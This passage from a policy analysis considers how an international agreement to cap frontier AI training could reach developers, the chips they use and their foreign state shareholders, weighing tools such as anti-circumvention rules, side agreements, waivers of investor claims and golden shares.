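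*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries instead of firms. Certified countries could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips to those countries. Each country's regulator would license large models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. A firm's licence would depend partly on its security and its record of compliance. The proposal includes a register of who owns AI hardware, but its licence conditions do not mention who owns the firm.

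Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation agreement under which only countries with approved AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. He wants each government to oversee systems trained on its territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory". That wording would cover an American developer that trained a system in Abu Dhabi, whereas "within its jurisdiction" might not.

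The Council of Europe (2024) opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature. It shows how a treaty can treat private firms more lightly than the state, though it does not limit training. Article 3, in the Council of the EU's copy, applies the convention to public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". For other private actors, governments must "address risks and impacts" but have more choice about how. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted this difference, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Frontier developers mostly act for themselves, so a restraint commitment with the same split would apply its weaker rules to the firms that matter most.

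The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 binds firms even more loosely. President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no legal duties for now, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that it leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

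Foreign investors could have more influence under the accord than under a law. Investors have the most sway over choices a company is free to make, and a company can interpret a voluntary promise narrowly or drop it. China is not a party to the accord, so it would have no legal grounds to complain if a company did so.

### Limits that follow the developer and the chips

A scope clause could require each state to prohibit training runs above the agreed size:

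- by anyone on its territory;
- by any company incorporated or headquartered there, and by that company's subsidiaries, wherever they train;
- by anyone who uses chips that the state exported on condition that they stay within the limit.

A final sentence could add that these duties apply whoever owns the company's shares. That would change little in law, since a company's nationality does not normally depend on its shareholders, but it would stop a government from citing a foreign shareholder as an excuse.

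Aviation treaties have moved in the same direction. Older agreements let a country turn away a treaty partner's airline unless the partner's nationals had "substantial ownership and effective control" of it. This made it hard for airlines to raise money abroad. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has since promoted an alternative test based on where the airline has its principal place of business and whether its home regulator effectively supervises it.

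The clause would close the largest gap in a purely territorial limit, which is that a developer could avoid it by renting computers abroad. Its main drawback is conflict with the country where those computers are. The UAE could order a developer's Emirati subsidiary to honour its contracts and keep training, much as a Dutch court ordered Sensor to deliver its equipment despite an American ban. The clause would work much better if the host country had accepted the same limit.

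### Closing the ways round a limit

A developer might get around a compute cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones. With a cap of 10^26 operations, one company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 and give the weights to a partner, which could continue with another 6 × 10^25. Each run would be legal, but the finished model would have used 20% more than the cap. A rule could prevent this by counting all the training that went into the same weights toward the cap.

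A cap on training runs should count two companies' runs together only if one company controls the other or the same owner controls both. If the rule combined companies that shared any investor, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would have to fit their largest runs under one cap because MGX has invested in all three, even though it controls none of them.

Scher and colleagues include a similar rule for hardware, under which states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape monitoring. Their ban on assisting research also covers work divided between countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government is responsible for its own part. Trager and colleagues would forbid data centres from serving unlicensed AI firms, which would make it harder for an investor to finance a replacement developer.

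These rules are harder to enforce than a simple cap, because inspectors would need records of where a model's weights came from and developers would worry about trade secrets.

### Agreements with shareholder states

A shareholder state could join the main agreement or sign a narrower one alongside it. The narrower agreement could require the state to keep its funds from financing work that the main agreement restricts, to refuse to host such work, and to admit inspectors to large data centres.

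Taiwan offers a precedent for a side agreement. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip industry. An agreement of this kind with the UAE should include the rival state or an international inspectorate. If the UAE made its promise only to Washington, Washington could release it, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on the promise.

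A side agreement might require large concessions. Abu Dhabi could ask for more chips or military help, and its bargaining position would be strongest once its data centres were full. The agreement would bind only the government that signed it, so Japan would still need a law or some other authority to stop SoftBank from financing a developer elsewhere.

Foreign shareholdings could make such an agreement easier to enforce. The MIRI draft lists "asset restrictions" among the measures that states should normally try before they use force. MGX's Anthropic shares are worth at least $20 billion, and the United States could threaten to freeze them if the UAE broke its promise. A host with no American investments would have less to lose.

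### Giving up compensation claims

The United States and a shareholder state could agree that investors may not seek compensation for measures that carry out the restraint commitment. The Trans-Pacific Partnership contained a similar exception, which let governments block arbitration claims over tobacco control. The United States never joined that agreement, but Singapore accepted the exception in the version that took effect in 2018.

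Amending the US–Singapore trade agreement might take years. The two governments' joint committee could act faster by issuing an interpretation, which arbitrators must follow. The United States, Canada and Mexico did this in 2001 to narrow the meaning of "fair and equitable treatment" in their trade agreement. Cases were pending at the time, and one tribunal complained that the interpretation looked more like an amendment. The United States and Singapore could avoid that complaint by issuing theirs before the limit took effect.

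A government could instead ask each fund to give up its claims when it buys new shares from a developer. This wouldn't cover a fund that buys Anthropic shares on the stock market, because that fund signs no contract with the company.

A waiver would protect the US budget more than it would protect the limit, because a tribunal could not order the United States to lift the limit anyway. It would also not stop lawsuits under the US Constitution, where far more money is at stake. Singapore would probably want something in return, such as a guarantee that its investors would get any compensation that American shareholders received.

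### Reporting who owns what

A commitment could require developers to report any shareholder with more than 1% of their shares, and anyone with a board seat, access to technical information or a contract to supply computing. At Anthropic, 1% is about 133 million shares, so the company would have to name MGX. The current American rule starts at 5% of a class of voting shares. Britain already requires disclosure at 3% of the votes, and lets a listed company ask who is behind shares that a broker holds. A court can restrict the shares if the holder does not answer.

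The duty could be a condition of the developer's licence under a scheme like that of Trager and colleagues. The duty would help the home government identify who might sue, who might lobby and whose country to approach for a side agreement.

Reports of changes in foreign ownership would give a rival state almost no information about compliance. If China learned that MGX had doubled its stake in Anthropic, it would be no closer to knowing whether Anthropic had trained a forbidden model. China could also use the information to exaggerate foreign influence and demand better terms. The reports should therefore go first to the home government, while inspectors concentrate on chips and training runs.

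### Non-voting shares and trustees

A commitment could require foreign state investors to hold non-voting shares or to let independent trustees vote their shares. American defence rules already use trustees. When a foreign company owns an American contractor that handles classified information, the government may require the owner to hand its votes to American citizens with security clearances. The owner still receives the profits.

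Either method would change little at the leading American developers, where founders, a foundation or Musk can already outvote every foreign fund. Either would be more useful at Tencent, where Prosus has about 23% of the votes. Neither would reduce an investor's power to withhold its next payment, because that power doesn't depend on votes.

Losing voting rights matters little to a passive fund and more to an investor that expects a say. Some investors might pay less for shares without votes. A government that took votes from foreign investors but not from American ones might also face a discrimination claim under a trade agreement.

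### Golden shares and government stakes

The US government has used the threat of its golden share to make a foreign-owned company change its plans. Under the 2025 agreement that allowed Nippon Steel to buy US Steel, US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or incorporation abroad, shift production overseas, or close certain plants early. In September 2025, the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, but it dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned its chief executive that Trump would use the golden share, the Wall Street Journal reported.

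This is good evidence that a golden share can work quickly, even when a foreign company owns all the ordinary shares. But Trump had political reasons to keep an American plant open. To enforce a limit on AI, he or a later president would have to use the veto to restrict an American company's growth.

A golden share in a developer could let the government veto training runs above the agreed size, transfers of model weights abroad, and any move by the company to another country. The developer would have accepted the veto in its charter, so it would find it harder to argue in court that officials had exceeded their powers. A mitigation agreement could contain similar terms, but only if a foreign investment had given CFIUS a reason to impose them.

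A government that holds a golden share may choose not to use it, so a rival would want a treaty that required the home state to veto any run above the limit. The rival would also want to know how the United States would get the share, because Anthropic does not need government approval of the kind Nippon Steel sought.

An ordinary government stake would do less for restraint and could work against it. Talks in July 2026 about a 5% US government stake in OpenAI do not appear to have led to a deal by early December. Such a stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's last private valuation, and would not by itself let the government appoint a director. If a limit on training cut OpenAI's value by 30%, the government would lose about $13 billion on its investment.

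Ordinary shares may bring little power. The US government's 2025 stake in Intel, of about 10%, came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

EU rules on the free movement of capital would limit France's freedom to use a golden share at Mistral. In 2002, the EU's Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because it gave ministers too much discretion. On the same day, the court upheld Belgium's special rights over gas and pipeline companies. Those rights let ministers oppose only certain decisions, within strict time limits and subject to court review. A French veto limited to training runs of a stated size would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general power to block Mistral's decisions.

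### Three tests

The table shows how much each tool would add in three situations, assuming that the United States has promised to cap training.

| Tool | Japanese investor owns 13% | Developer trains in Abu Dhabi | Singaporean investor claims compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on developers and chips | Enough to bind the developer | Covers the developer, but not every local competitor | Keeps the limit in force |
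| Rules against circumvention | Useful if the investor backs a copy elsewhere | Needed to control weights and split runs | No effect |
| Agreement with the other state | Helpful | Needed | Needed for a general waiver |
| Waiver of claims | Little effect | Little effect | Could block the claim |
| Ownership reports | Little effect; the stake is public | Little effect | Identify possible claimants |
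| Non-voting shares | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Golden share | Useful if the developer tries to leave | Could block a transfer of weights | No effect |

#### A Japanese investor with 13%

SoftBank, a Japanese company, is a foreign shareholder in OpenAI. The American limit would bind OpenAI because it is an American company, and SoftBank could neither outvote OpenAI's foundation nor bring a claim under an investment treaty. The limit could take effect without Japan signing anything.

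SoftBank could still refuse to invest again, and the US government might then have to help OpenAI pay its bills. A commitment could mention such help in advance, so that a rival would not mistake it for a subsidy for breaking the rules.

#### A developer that trains in the Gulf

The 100,000 chips in the earlier example of an Abu Dhabi data centre would need about 12 days to reach a cap of 10^26 operations, but less than three hours to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. Inspectors who visited every few months would probably learn of a violation only after the run had finished, so they would need continuous monitoring at the site.

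Even if the limit covered American companies and exported chips, only the UAE could admit inspectors or stop an Emirati company from training on Chinese chips. Washington should therefore get the UAE's agreement before shipping more chips, while it can still withhold them. It would need the same agreement even if no Emirati fund owned shares in the developer.

#### A Singaporean investor that claims compensation

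If GIC claimed $5.25 billion over a general limit, as in the earlier example of a 1% holder, the United States could argue in its defence that the limit protected its essential security. That defence would be much stronger if the American and Singaporean governments had already issued an interpretation stating that a non-discriminatory limit required by the AI agreement does not breach the investment chapter.

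In case Singapore refuses, the commitment should state explicitly that a state must still restrain the developer even if it has to pay an investor. A rival would then know that the promise would still hold if GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, won its claim.

### Would more signatories make agreement harder?

Each additional signatory can delay a treaty or ask for something in return. If each government had a 90% chance of approving the treaty in time, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them would approve it in time would be 81% for two governments and 35% for ten. Real decisions are not independent, but the example shows why negotiators should not require every shareholder state to approve the treaty before it takes effect.

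The states that would need to sign are those with the chips, data centres or skilled staff to continue the work that the commitment restricts. Most shareholder states would not need to sign just because they own shares. Belfield argues that his chip agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The last three are also shareholder states, because ASML (Netherlands), SoftBank (Japan), and Samsung and SK hynix (South Korea) own shares in frontier developers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be needed as hosts of data centres. The other states with known stakes in American developers are mainly Singapore, Qatar and Oman, whose signatures would be useful but not essential.

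Belfield's small group doesn't show that a US–Chinese agreement could be equally small, because his group would control supplies to a rival rather than exchange promises with it. He thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely than one that included China. Scher and colleagues warn that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

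They deal with the problem of numbers by separating membership from decision-making. Any state may join their agreement, but only the members of its executive council can change it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Singapore could therefore join without gaining the power to block a decision. The governments behind Urenco do have that power, because the Treaty of Almelo requires unanimity. Countries without a vote might demand more in return for joining, and some might stay out.

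Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few states while wider talks continue. If those talks fail, the smaller agreement remains, and it may give other states a reason to compromise. For AI restraint, the first group would have to include the two main rivals, the chip suppliers and the largest hosts. Singapore, Qatar or Oman could join later, and the suppliers could require them to join before selling them enough chips for a forbidden training run.
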